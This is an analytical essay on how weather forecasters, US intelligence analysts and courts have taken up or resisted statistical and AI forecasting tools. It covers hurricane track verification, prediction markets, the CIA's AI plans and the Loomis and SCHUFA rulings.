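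Every forecaster at Neborough used models. At each change of shift, the outgoing forecaster told the incoming one which models had seemed most believable that day and why, but the incoming forecaster felt free to change the forecast. Daipha concludes that forecasting will always be more craft than science. Much of the craft at Neborough consisted of choosing among models and correcting their output.

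The harder change came in about 2003, when the weather service had forecasters start producing digital maps, with a value for every small square of the country, instead of typing the forecast as text. Daipha found that five years later, after a complete change of work schedules, Neborough's forecasters were still struggling to keep up. Staff cuts and a growing list of required products made this worse.

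The new maps also made forecasters easier to score and replace. In *Notes on The National Digital Forecast DatabaseVerification* (Mollner 2005), a weather service scientist records questions about whether the new accuracy figures represented local offices fairly, including in comparison with MOS. By 2009 a computer could fill in the maps itself, and Ruth (2009) found that these automatic maps were about as accurate as the forecasters' maps wherever weather stations represented the surrounding land well. A forecaster can leave the numbers on a filled-in map unchanged, whereas writing a paragraph requires deciding what to say. Standard forms similarly prepared the way for automatic decisions in the Dutch student grants office.

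These complaints were about workload, scoring and the nature of the job, not whether models work. On the nature of the job, Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues (2022) asked in *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication* whether editing automated forecasts is "really 'forecasting'".

Forecasters kept the job of issuing warnings. At Neborough, staff turned to routine forecasts only after dealing with any dangerous weather. Daipha describes an afternoon when storms threatened and the office called a forecaster, Phil, away from administrative work. Phil loaded saved storm displays, conferred with a colleague, and was ready within fifteen minutes to issue the day's first severe thunderstorm watch, rubbing his hands with excitement.

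A probability is also not enough to issue a warning, because someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one tornado. *To Err on the Side of Caution*, a dissertation on weather service warnings, finds that forecasters value care for the public as well as accuracy, although care is less visible in their identity as scientific experts. Stuart and colleagues expect that as inputs become more accurate, forecasters will edit them only for high-impact events and spend more time advising people such as emergency managers. In Abbott's terms this is a division of labour, and the profession kept the most prestigious part.

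### AI models in official use

Newer AI models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another, instead of solving the physical equations. Once trained, they run much faster than models that solve those equations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body whose forecasts national weather services use, began running its own AI model operationally on 25 February 2025. On 1 July, it added a version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes.

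In *Forecast performance 2025*, Haiden and Chevallier report that the AI model's errors are typically 5–15% smaller than those of ECMWF's physical model. For rain, the improvement amounts to half a day to a day of extra notice. The AI model locates tropical cyclones better but tends to underestimate their strength. ECMWF runs both models, and its *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the physical model "indispensable" for fine detail because it uses a 9 km grid, while the AI model uses a 31 km one. These figures compare the two models and do not measure the performance of human forecasters.

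The US National Hurricane Center provides that comparison. In 2025 it used AI models in live forecasting for the first time, including one from Google DeepMind. The table gives the average distance, in nautical miles, between the forecast and actual positions of Atlantic storms that year, using figures from the *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). The baseline is a simple statistical model that uses the storm's current motion and the behavior of past storms, but no data on the rest of the atmosphere. The consensus program combines several models and corrects their usual errors.

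| Hours ahead | Baseline | Consensus program | Official forecast | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 88.8 | 31.3 | 31.1 | 26.4 |
| 48 | 191.0 | 52.5 | 49.2 | 41.4 |
| 72 | 293.5 | 87.4 | 81.4 | 66.5 |
| 96 | 377.2 | 118.4 | 113.9 | 111.7 |
| 120 | 428.8 | 162.4 | 168.5 | 173.1 |

At 48 hours the consensus program cut the baseline's error by 138.5 miles, and the forecasters cut it by another 3.3, a useful but comparatively small gain. DeepMind's error was 16% smaller than the forecasters' at 48 hours and 18% smaller at 72, so the report's phrase "slightly outperformed" somewhat understates the difference. At five days the forecasters did a little better. In the eastern Pacific, by contrast, the two were about level for the first day, and DeepMind's error was 22% smaller at five days. There were only 59 five-day forecasts in one ocean and 49 in the other, many of them for the same few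 storms, so chance could account for much of the difference at that range.

Forecasters did better on storm strength. In the Atlantic, their errors were about the same as those of DeepMind's model, and from 2023 to 2025 they detected more cases of rapid intensification (a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots in a day) than the models available to them. Most of that period came before DeepMind's model, so it is too early to say whether forecasters will keep this lead. Their lead fits the argument that professionals add most in rare cases.

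Congress requires federal agencies to set performance goals, and the hurricane centre has one for its average Atlantic track error at 48 hours. The 2025 goal was 52 miles and the result was 53.4. If the centre had issued DeepMind's track in the 135 cases in the comparison and its own in the other 13, the average would have been about 46 miles. Nobody could have known this in advance, since the model was new and had not been available for the first two storms, so it was sensible for forecasters to give it limited weight that summer.

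The 2026 figures are harder to explain by caution alone. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports numbers compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. DeepMind's track forecasts were more accurate than the official ones, by as much as 30% at five days. The two were about equally accurate on storm strength, and the older consensus program did best. These figures are unofficial, and a full official account of 2026 may be some months away, since the centre published its 2025 verification in late March 2026. The Atlantic will add little to that account because NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts ten named storms there and only one hurricane.

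The forecasters give up some accuracy on purpose. Models can shift a storm's predicted path back and forth every six hours, and an official deciding whether to evacuate a coast needs a forecast that changes only for good reason. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its predicted track jumped around while the official forecast moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Steadiness is a legitimate aim that average error does not measure, much as considering a defendant's youth was for Virginia's sentencing judges. But no one has published how much accuracy forecasters lose by keeping the forecast steady, so some of the 30% may come from giving too little weight to a better forecast.

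The centre has also been slow to say in public that a model beat it. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that the official forecast surpasses "any individual model forecast" across many storms. The centre's own report shows that a model beat the official forecast for Atlantic storm tracks up to four days ahead in 2025.

### Staff concerns

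Hogsett answers "a resounding 'no'" when asked whether AI will replace hurricane forecasters, arguing that someone has to judge the tools and explain the risk. Stuart and colleagues go further and call it a misconception that more automation means fewer people. Almost all of them are meteorologists, so they have a stake in this. They concede that some decades from now people may mainly design algorithms, check results and deal with users. They also report that plans to adjust or reduce staffing have made forecasters more worried about their role, which can damage morale and make staff harder to keep.

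The largest recent job losses came from budget politics, not AI. Gizmodo's *Here’s Why Weather Forecasts Have Seemed So Inaccurate Lately* reports that the US government fired 880 employees of NOAA, the weather service's parent agency, in February 2025, and that NOAA approved more than 1,000 deferred resignations or buyouts two months later. The weather service then stopped or reduced balloon launches at 11 sites, which leaves less data for both physical and AI models. Forecasters who lived through these cuts have reason to wonder whether a future budget office will use DeepMind's scores to justify more.

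### Why uptake was easier, and what carries over to politics

Weather forecasters find out quickly whether they were right. In the years that Dallavalle and Dagostaro studied, a local office issued rain probabilities for three periods twice a day, or about 2,190 scored forecasts a year for one city. Many of these forecasts covered the same weather, but a ministry with ten questions a year would still need about two centuries to make as many. This feedback may not make individuals much better, since Goldberg's judges barely learned from theirs. It does let an agency tell within a season or two whether a new tool deserves more weight. Some government forecasts, such as those of monthly asylum claims or inflation, come close to this, but forecasts of coups do not.

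Agreement on scoring also helped. Rain counts as having fallen if a gauge collects at least a hundredth of an inch in twelve hours. A hurricane's position takes more judgement, because the centre's staff draw a smoothed version of each storm's path afterwards and score themselves against it, but any dispute is over a few miles. The outcomes of political questions are much easier to dispute. Forecasting sites therefore write detailed rules for judging the outcome before anyone forecasts, and a ministry could do the same. However, the question with clear rules may not be the one the minister cares about. A count of ceasefire violations, for example, is easy to score but may reveal little about whether the peace will last. Mollner's note shows that even meteorologists argued about scores when the scores began to reflect on their own offices.

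Abbott's theory implies that meteorologists accepted machine forecasts mostly because they built the tools themselves from physics they understood. That explanation fits MOS and ECMWF's AI model well, but it fits DeepMind's model less well. DeepMind's model came from a company and contains no physical equations, and Hogsett says that researchers are still working out why such models produce the answers they do. The hurricane centre was still using it within a season. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Google's engineers worked closely with the centre's scientists, and the centre tested the model before forecasters relied on it. So a profession may accept an outsider's tool that it cannot fully explain if it helps to develop the tool and can check the results for itself. A foreign ministry could ask the supplier of an AI forecaster for the same arrangement, but it would need staff who know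 how to run the tests.

Forecasters also kept the final say. From 1972 onwards they used the machine's numbers as guidance, and a person signed the forecasts and warnings. In Dietvorst's experiments, people were much more willing to use a model when they could adjust its forecasts, and the weather service gave its staff that freedom for decades. This is the easiest condition to reproduce in political forecasting, since nobody proposes to let a language model issue travel warnings by itself. The drawback is that forecasters can go on discounting a model after it has become more accurate than they are. The weather service can at least measure the resulting loss of accuracy, because it stores both forecasts.

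Hurricane forecasts are easier to score than political ones because a forecast doesn't change the hurricane. Suppose an AI forecaster correctly gives each of ten governments a 60% chance of a coup, and diplomats who read the forecasts manage to cut the risk to 30%. About three coups happen instead of six. The forecasts get an average Brier score of 0.30, worse than forecasting 50% every time, although each was right when the AI made it. An agency that acts on good forecasts could therefore conclude that its forecaster is bad, a problem it would not have if it ignored them. Weather services have a mild version of this problem when they predict deaths or damage, which a good warning reduces, so they base their accuracy scores on the storm's path and strength. A ministry could similarly score its tool mainly on events it has no power to influence, such as elections in distant countries, and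 then decide how far to trust it on the others.

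## Intelligence agencies: why accurate forecasts went unused

American intelligence analysts, like AI forecasters, estimate how likely events are, such as a government falling or a country testing a missile. Between 2010 and 2020, their agencies paid for two systems that pooled many people's probabilities on such questions. Both systems forecast accurately, but analysts almost never used either in their reports because of a dislike of probabilities that goes back to the early Cold War. This is the closest precedent for AI forecasts in policy.

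### Kent's odds and Becker's computers

In March 1951 the agencies issued an estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later a senior State Department planner asked Sherman Kent, a historian on the board that had produced the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he answered 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the planner, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

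Nobody attacked Yugoslavia, so the board member who put the odds at 20% would get a Brier score of 0.04 and the one who put them at 80% would get 0.64, although both had approved the same sentence. An agency that writes this way cannot learn much from its record, because it cannot tell which of its forecasts were good.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart that tied a few phrases to numbers.

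| Phrase | Chance | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

A few offices pasted the chart on their walls. Some fairly important people never bothered to find out what it was for, and many others laughed at it. The most serious opponents, whom Kent called the "poets", thought it gave language a false precision. Their best argument was that if a minister takes only a general impression from a report, a writer who labours over the exact odds has wasted the effort. Kent admitted this was true and deplored it.

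Rank also made an agreed vocabulary hard to enforce. When the head of the CIA chaired the final review and scribbled in a new phrase, no junior drafter could say it was not allowed. Kent soon gave up on the vocabulary, and the CIA's own introduction to his essay concedes that the effort to quantify judgements "did not prevail". *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, by Kent's colleague Wark, reports a survey in which people broadly agreed on what "probable" meant but disagreed about many other expressions.

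The National Intelligence Council, which replaced Kent's office, later revived the chart as a legend in its reports that gives a percentage range for words such as "probably". A legend makes a forecast clearer but no more accurate. *Beacon and Warning* (2018) points out that the estimates from Kent's office were often wrong, and compares Kent's faith in a science of prediction with today's excitement about machine learning. The comparison is a fair warning about untested methods, but the agencies did test the two systems they later paid for.

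Kent's colleagues objected to numbers, and others in the CIA were already worrying about machines. In 1960 Joseph Becker, in *The Computer*, told the agency's staff that computers were "extensions of human skills" and would not do their thinking for them. He thought economic analysts would eventually build mathematical models to forecast the effects of expected changes, an early description of conditional forecasting. Malphurs (2026), a CIA analyst who reread the article for *We Have Been Here Before*, notes that Becker expected people to resist the idea of the machine "taking over". Becker wanted a training programme timed to fit the rest of the changeover, which would take five to seven years.

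Computers became ordinary equipment in intelligence work, but numerical probabilities remained rare in intelligence reports. A general dislike of machines therefore explains little of what happened next.

### A market that never opened

In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was preparing the Policy Analysis Market, where traders would have bet on political, economic and military events in the Middle East. In July two senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced it as a market in terrorism and death. Its website had given the assassination of Yasser Arafat as an example of a possible bet. The Pentagon cancelled the project the next day. Nobody had made a trade yet, so the market's accuracy played no part in the decision.

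### The prediction market and the ACE tournament

Seven years later, in 2010, the agencies tried again with a market that used no real money. The office of the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees all the agencies, opened the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on the government's classified network and ran it with IARPA, the agencies' research funder. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) recounts this history.

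In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Suppose a contract priced at 60 points pays 100 points if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by June. The price implies a chance of about 60%. An analyst who thinks the chance is 75% can buy the contract and expect to gain 15 points on average. The purchase pushes the price up, so the analyst's opinion becomes part of the forecast.

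The market drew about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. A later comparison found these forecasts more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. However, scoring a traditional report requires turning its wording into numbers, and Kent's colleagues showed how differently people can read the same phrase. Some of the market's lead could therefore come from vague writing in the reports rather than poor judgement, although vague writing is also a problem for the reports' readers.

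Samotin and colleagues report one interviewee's estimate that analysts cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished products in all the time it ran. That would be about one citation for every 9,500 to 19,000 forecasts. Even if the estimate is too low by a factor of ten, the market had very little influence on what policymakers read.

The market also lacked a long-term owner. The National Intelligence Council took charge of it for a time, then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided their job was to develop new methods, not to run a finished one. Funding ended in 2020.

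IARPA's second project, the Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme (ACE), ran from 2010 to 2015. Teams of researchers competed in it to get the best forecasts out of a crowd. They used prediction polls, in which people state a probability directly instead of trading. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It trained its volunteers to use base rates and avoid common biases, put them into teams, and gave more weight to the forecasts of the most accurate, whom it called superforecasters.

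Suppose three ordinary volunteers put the chance of a coup at 40% and one superforecaster puts it at 10%. The plain average is 32.5%, but giving the superforecaster's answer triple weight lowers it to 25%.

ACE's forecasts were more accurate than the prediction market's, even though its volunteers came from the general public and the market's traders worked on a classified network. This weakens the argument that only people with secret information can forecast such events well. The two projects also used different methods, however, so the result does not show that secret information is useless for forecasting. The agencies circulated Good Judgment's training material to analysts, but none of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to put forecasts from prediction polls into a finished report.

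### Five explanations and 25 interviews

Samotin and colleagues drew five possible explanations from earlier research and interviewed 25 national security professionals between June 2021 and May 2022. The interviewees had worked in the State Department, the Defense Department, Congress, the National Security Council and several intelligence agencies. They ranged from a regional analyst to a National Security Advisor, and their median time in government was 12 years. An answer could count towards more than one explanation, and the average was 1.8 explanations per answer.

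| Explanation | What it means | Interviewees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | Analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts, and no office is responsible for them | 15 | 60% |
| Lack of interest | Decision-makers do not find numerical probabilities useful | 14 | 56% |
| Perceived efficacy | People doubt the forecasts' accuracy or do not know about it | 12 | 48% |
| Ease of use | The platforms take too much time or effort | 2 | 8% |
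| Opacity | People distrust a method they cannot follow | 2 | 8% |

Interviewees' answers about bureaucratic politics were partly about status. One thought crowd forecasts were disruptive because they give a junior analyst's opinion as much weight as a senior one's. Another suspected that middle managers feared a system that would record where they had been wrong. A third said that only a disaster on the scale of 9/11 makes people accept that they need other sources.

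Analysts have to document the basis for each judgement in a finished report, and one interviewee thought they might have used the market more if it had been easier to cite in the required way.

Many people in the agencies also did not know the market's track record. One analyst had assumed that its forecasters "were bored" and "did not have an actual job". Another interviewee thought the agencies had started too early, before Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* made the method widely known.

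Abbott's theory of competition between professions only partly fits these answers. It implies that analysts should accept a tool their own profession controls, and the agencies owned the prediction market and drew its forecasts from their own network. But an analyst who covers one country has a small territory of their own, and most of the people forecasting that country's future in the market work on other desks. The theory may fit individual desks better than the profession as a whole.

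Fear of a written record of errors fits Hood's theory of blame avoidance better, and it could also explain why thousands of people made forecasts that hardly anyone cited. People risk very little when they forecast for points in a game, but an analyst who puts the crowd's 30% estimate into a report for the White House has to defend it.

### How much weight the interviews can bear

Samotin and colleagues recruited their 25 interviewees from people they knew through forecasting projects or academic research, and from people those contacts recommended, so the sample was not random. Nearly everyone they approached agreed to talk. All the interviewees knew something about the platforms, so the sample leaves out people who had never heard of the market, who may have been a large part of the problem. All three researchers had also published with Mellers and Tetlock, whose method the agencies had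 neglected.

The order of the top three explanations means little. First and third place differ by only three people, and a gap that small could easily arise by chance (p = 0.48). The gap between the top three and the bottom two is much too large to be explained by chance (p < 0.001), but the coding may have widened it.

The main question was how to make sure that new forecasting initiatives "become more permanent programs". The researchers read the answers as explanations for a past failure, although the question was about remedies. People asked about remedies have reason to talk about budgets, mandates and sponsors, but little reason to mention that a probability is hard to interpret. The researchers also coded generously, linking an answer to an explanation if any one of them saw a connection, and then debated their differences until they agreed.

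Opacity may matter more than the 8% figure suggests. When the researchers asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, most answers were about how the platform worked, where its information came from or who had taken part. One interviewee said that policymakers struggle to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it. Samotin and colleagues discuss that answer under lack of interest, but it could equally be a complaint about opacity.

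If so, AI forecasters have an advantage over the crowds because they give reasons for their forecasts, although those reasons may not be what produced the forecasts.

### Whether a better probability would change the decision

One interviewee argued that most high-stakes choices do not depend on whether an event has a 20% or 40% chance of happening. Another said that forecasting tools make analysis more accurate without making it more useful. If they are right, officials lost very little by ignoring the forecasts.

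The first argument depends on who reads the forecast. Suppose an embassy will send families home if the chance of a coup passes 10%, and a company will close its office if it passes 30%. Raising the forecast from 20% to 40% would change the company's decision but not the embassy's. If the thresholds of everyone who reads a report were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the same increase would change the decision of one reader in five. A forecast that goes to a single minister about a single choice is therefore worth less than one that goes to many officials with different choices to make.

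Samotin and colleagues add that even the difference between 30% and 35% in a crowd forecast carries reliable information. They also cite experiments in which such small differences influenced the decisions of national security professionals. The experiments show that professionals can use precise probabilities when a researcher provides them, but do not show whether they would ask for them.

The second argument is stronger because it concerns the choice of questions. *Collaborative Intelligence* (Turan, Hickman and Barrett, 2024), a policy memo that supports crowd forecasting, concedes that the earlier tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and resolve, at the expense of policy relevance.

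Turan and colleagues propose that the officials who will use the forecasts help write the questions and be able to request new ones quickly in a crisis. They also quote Jason Matheny, a former head of IARPA, who argued that decisions on the scale of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost trillions of dollars, so a one-point improvement in forecasting would be worth tens of billions. That estimate holds only if leaders would have chosen differently after hearing a better forecast, which the interviewees doubted.

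AI forecasters could help make forecasts more relevant to policy, since they can answer a hundred narrow questions about one policy for less than it costs to assemble a crowd of forecasters to answer a single question. However, policy questions are usually conditional, and AI has done worst on conditional forecasts.

### Champions, mandates and owners

Most of the interviewees who blamed lack of interest thought a few powerful "champions" among policymakers would be enough. If one senior official asked to see the crowd's forecast in each report, analysts would start to supply it. One interviewee suggested putting some forecasts into the President's Daily Brief, because other offices would then want the same exposure. Another thought a few stories about forecasts that had changed a decision would persuade analysts more than any rigorous study of accuracy.

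These suggestions are plausible but untested, because no champion had appeared. They also imply that a tool that depends on one official's enthusiasm may disappear when that official leaves. Kent's chart lost its only firm supporter when Foster left.

The researchers asked interviewees whether analysts should have to mention a relevant crowd forecast and explain any disagreement with it, and 60% said yes. Supporters thought the requirement would bring disagreements into the open and make it harder to select only convenient judgements as a report moved up the hierarchy. Opponents expected analysts to comply superficially, or to resent the forecasting tool and undermine it.

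Ten interviewees said the office of the Director of National Intelligence should run a future platform, and eight named the National Intelligence Council. These two bodies had started the prediction market and then given it up. Samotin and colleagues recommend giving the director's office a new unit whose only job would be to put analytic tools into use across the agencies. The unit would be responsible for tools like the prediction market, which researchers would not run and an analytic body did not want.

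### Britain's Cosmic Bazaar

In Britain, by contrast, intelligence assessments follow a standard "probability yardstick", under which "likely" means 55–75%, so analysts there have accepted something close to the chart that Kent could not establish. In 2020 the government opened an internal forecasting platform called Cosmic Bazaar. The Economist reported a year later that 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts on it.

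In America, all the interviewees liked the idea of inviting allies, and half of those with an opinion wanted only an unclassified platform. One of them thought a classified market could be too short-sighted. Samotin and colleagues recommend studying Cosmic Bazaar to learn how such design choices affect use. Counting forecasts is not enough to measure use, since the American market attracted far more than Cosmic Bazaar and still had almost no influence. A better measure would be how often British assessments cite the platform, and whether their authors change a judgement after looking at it.

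### The CIA's AI "coworkers"

By 2026 the CIA's leaders were pushing for the adoption of AI. In 2024, *The Future of Intelligence Analysis*, a report by the American think tank SCSP and the Australian think tank ASPI, had described managers of analysts who banned generative AI or limited it to narrow uses such as summarising documents. Some of them doubted that it added much to the work of highly trained experts.

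In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time and had had more than 300 AI projects the year before. According to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, Ellis expects AI "coworkers" inside the analysts' software to help draft key judgements, edit text and compare drafts with the agency's professional standards. He also expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within ten years. Ellis said the coworkers would not do the analysts' thinking for them.

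In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), CIA director John Ratcliffe promised to "take smart risks", complained of a culture that had put process ahead of speed, and said that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach. The CIA used to take up to 24 months to buy a new system, plus at least nine more for a security review. It now aims to complete most purchases in six months, and had made nearly 400 in the six months before the speech. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that a presidential memo had also directed national security agencies to adopt AI quickly from several suppliers, but did not directly settle how much human involvement using AI would require.

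These figures count purchases and projects, not how much people rely on AI, and the prediction market also did well on a similar count of activity. Ellis's AI coworkers are also mainly drafting tools, which face different obstacles than probability forecasts do.

| Obstacle | Drafting assistant | Probability forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Professional incentives | Saves time and leaves the judgement to the analyst | May contradict the analyst, and the outcome will show who was closer |
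| Decision-makers' interest | They receive the usual kind of report | They have to want a number |
| Doubts about accuracy | The analyst can check the draft by reading it | A fair test needs many questions with known outcomes |
| Ease of use | It works inside familiar software | Someone has to write precise questions |
| Opacity | The analyst can rewrite any sentence that looks wrong | The analyst cannot fully check how the system reached its number |

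An agency could therefore have AI in every analyst's software within a few years and still leave accurate forecasts out of its reports. If analysts quickly adopted drafting tools, that would be weak evidence that they had become willing to weigh a machine's probability estimates against their own.

The two kinds of tool overlap in key judgements, which contain the words that express probability, so an assistant that drafts them also chooses the odds. Malphurs, who used AI to help write the article about Becker, found that it tended to sound authoritative and expressed uncertainty less readily. If an assistant changes "may" to "will probably" to make a sentence read better, it replaces an unstated chance with one of about 75% on Kent's chart, without anyone having made a forecast. An agency could reduce this risk by having analysts write down a number before drafting starts and having the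 assistant flag any wording that does not match it.

### What analysts wrote back

The CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, has published a range of practitioners' views on AI, few of which amount to resistance. Malphurs wants neither "missionary enthusiasm nor easy dismissal" and thinks the hardest problems are institutional: disordered data, unsuitable workflows and too little training. Malphurs adds that access to a tool does not make an officer competent to use it, and that a successful pilot can still fail because of security rules and record-keeping requirements. Unlike with Becker's computers, an analyst can try AI in ordinary language without an operator, so managers often have to decide how to govern a tool that people are already using.

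Others want faster change. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025) proposes that agencies collect, analyse and distribute intelligence simultaneously instead of in the traditional sequence. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior analyst at the CIA, warns that without change the agencies could become obsolete before they notice. *AI and Expertise*, written by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, starts from the idea that decision-makers delegate both gathering information and making sense of it to the agencies. On that view, an agency that uses an AI forecaster is delegating further, and it still owes its customers an explanation of what it has handed over.

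People who write for a professional journal are more engaged than most of their colleagues, and an analyst who ignores the software has no reason to submit an article about it. So these essays are better evidence of the arguments inside the agencies than of how common each opinion is.

### Whether orders remove the barriers

Ratcliffe and Ellis are the kind of champions the interviewees asked for. They control money, they can tell an office to take charge of a tool, and their support makes it safer for an ambitious analyst to be seen using AI. Their orders should weaken several of the old bureaucratic obstacles.

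The orders do less to remove the other obstacles. A CIA director cannot make a cabinet secretary want a probability, and the usual reader of a report may still prefer a story to a number. An instruction to move fast also doesn't make it less embarrassing for an analyst to have a wrong forecast on file. Pressure from above could shift the resistance from buying the tool to using its output, where it is harder to see. An analyst who must consult a forecasting tool can paste its figure into an annex and leave the main judgement unchanged.

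One interviewee proposed training analysts in how to disagree with a forecasting platform. This may do more good than a general order to use AI, because it assumes that some disagreements are justified and gives analysts a respectable way to express them. The agency could then score the disagreements separately to find out on which subjects its analysts forecast more accurately than the platform.

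### When leaders distrust their analysts

Pressure to adopt AI has a different meaning if leaders doubt the analysts it is supposed to help. Ratcliffe complained about bureaucracy, not analysts' judgements, and said good intelligence would always need good human judgement. But relations between American leaders and their analysts have been tense. In May 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, dismissed the National Intelligence Council's two top officials, shortly after the release of an assessment in which the council contradicted the administration's claims about Venezuela's links to a criminal gang. Gabbard's office said it was acting against politicised intelligence, while critics saw the dismissals as punishment for an unwelcome conclusion.

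A leader who distrusts analysts might welcome an AI forecast as a second opinion. This could be useful, because an official who hears 20% from the analysts and 45% from a well-tested AI has good reason to ask why they differ. The forecast could also protect the analysts. Porter argued that officials turn to numbers when outsiders doubt their judgement, and an analyst whose unpopular estimate of 20% is close to the AI's 22% is harder to accuse of bias. If both relied on the same reports, their agreement is weaker support than it looks, but it would still help the analyst defend the estimate.

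Leaders could misuse AI forecasts by asking repeatedly and quoting only the answer they want. If five AI systems forecast the same event, and their answers typically scatter around 30% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a leader who quotes only the highest will report about 42% on average. Rewording the question several times would have a similar effect, and the leader could still truthfully say that the figure came from a machine and not from anyone with a political motive.

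A crowd platform is harder to exploit in this way, because everyone on it can see the question and the forecast. An agency could give AI forecasts the same protection by fixing the question's wording and the list of systems before anyone runs them, recording every result, and sending the median to the analysts and the leader at the same time. Most interviewees favoured a rule that a report should give the forecast and explain any disagreement with it. With these safeguards, neither the analysts nor the leader would have been able to choose the forecast that the report had to address.

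## Who answers for a decision: laws, court rulings and official inquiries

A judge or benefits officer who trusts a bad risk score may have to justify the decision in court, because the person harmed can appeal, whereas an intelligence analyst who trusts a bad forecast mostly risks embarrassment. In Hood's theory of blame avoidance, officials compare the blame for wrongly following a tool with the blame for wrongly overriding it, and the law affects both. Many laws keep tools advisory so that a person remains responsible, but a few make the tool's output binding, which leaves the person much less to decide.

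### Loomis: a score that judges may consider

Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and operating a car without the owner's consent. COMPAS, the commercial score whose use in Florida ProPublica later criticised, rated Loomis high on all three of its risk scales. The judge mentioned these ratings when refusing probation, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five years under supervision.

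Loomis argued on appeal that the company kept its formula secret, that the score described groups instead of individuals, and that it took gender into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis could at least check the 21 answers about criminal history listed in the report, and that including gender made the predictions more accurate. But the court also ruled that judges may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. Nor may the score be the deciding factor in whether the person can safely live in the community under supervision. Judges must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence.

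The court also required written warnings alongside the score. Judges must be told, for example, that the formula is secret, that nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised questions about racial bias. They must also be told that the score can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person. Grove and Meehl would reply that a judge's experience also comes from other people's cases, and that judges get no written warning about relying on it.

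Loomis lost largely because the trial judge said the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, which means the score had a weight of advice of zero. A judge who wants to avoid a successful appeal therefore has good reason to use scores only to confirm a decision. Suppose the other facts leave a judge evenly split between prison and probation, and a high score tips the balance towards prison. Explaining this honestly would invite an appeal, so it would be safer for the judge to list only the other facts. The ruling may encourage judges to cite scores they agree with and leave out scores that changed their minds.

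The court still allowed judges to use scores in setting the terms of supervision and in diverting low-risk people from prison, although the second use fits awkwardly with the rule that a score may not determine who goes to prison. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the ruling by writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. An appeal court can tell which a judge did only from what the judge chose to write down.

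Justice Abrahamson thought the court was mistaken to refuse a brief from the company that made COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers, so she said the court "needed all the help it could get". The company had an obvious financial interest, but the justices could have allowed for that.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

Under European law, it matters how heavily people rely on a score. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that national law authorises with safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

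In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies that supply scores to argue that only their clients make the decisions. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that lenders made the decisions and it only sent them information.

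The court disagreed. A poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so producing the score was itself an automated decision. Otherwise OQ could not get a proper explanation, because SCHUFA would not owe her one for a decision it had not made, and the bank did not know how the score worked.

The ruling rested on a factual finding about how banks behaved, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, so the same software could be a decision aid in one office and an automated decision in another. Article 22 probably does not apply to a tool's score if caseworkers override half of its recommendations, but if they almost never do, the agency may need a law that authorises its use. Override rates have therefore become legal evidence, though many agencies don't record them.

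Rates of agreement between officials and scores are imperfect evidence of a score's influence, because officials might have made the same decisions without it. Suppose an agency's caseworkers refuse 970 of 1,000 applicants with poor scores, but would have refused 900 of them without seeing any score. The score changed 70 decisions, while a court following the SCHUFA ruling would see a refusal rate of 97%. The better a score is, the more often careful officials will agree with it, and the more it will seem to determine their decisions. An agency could lower the rate by telling staff to override a few scores at random, but this would not protect anyone.

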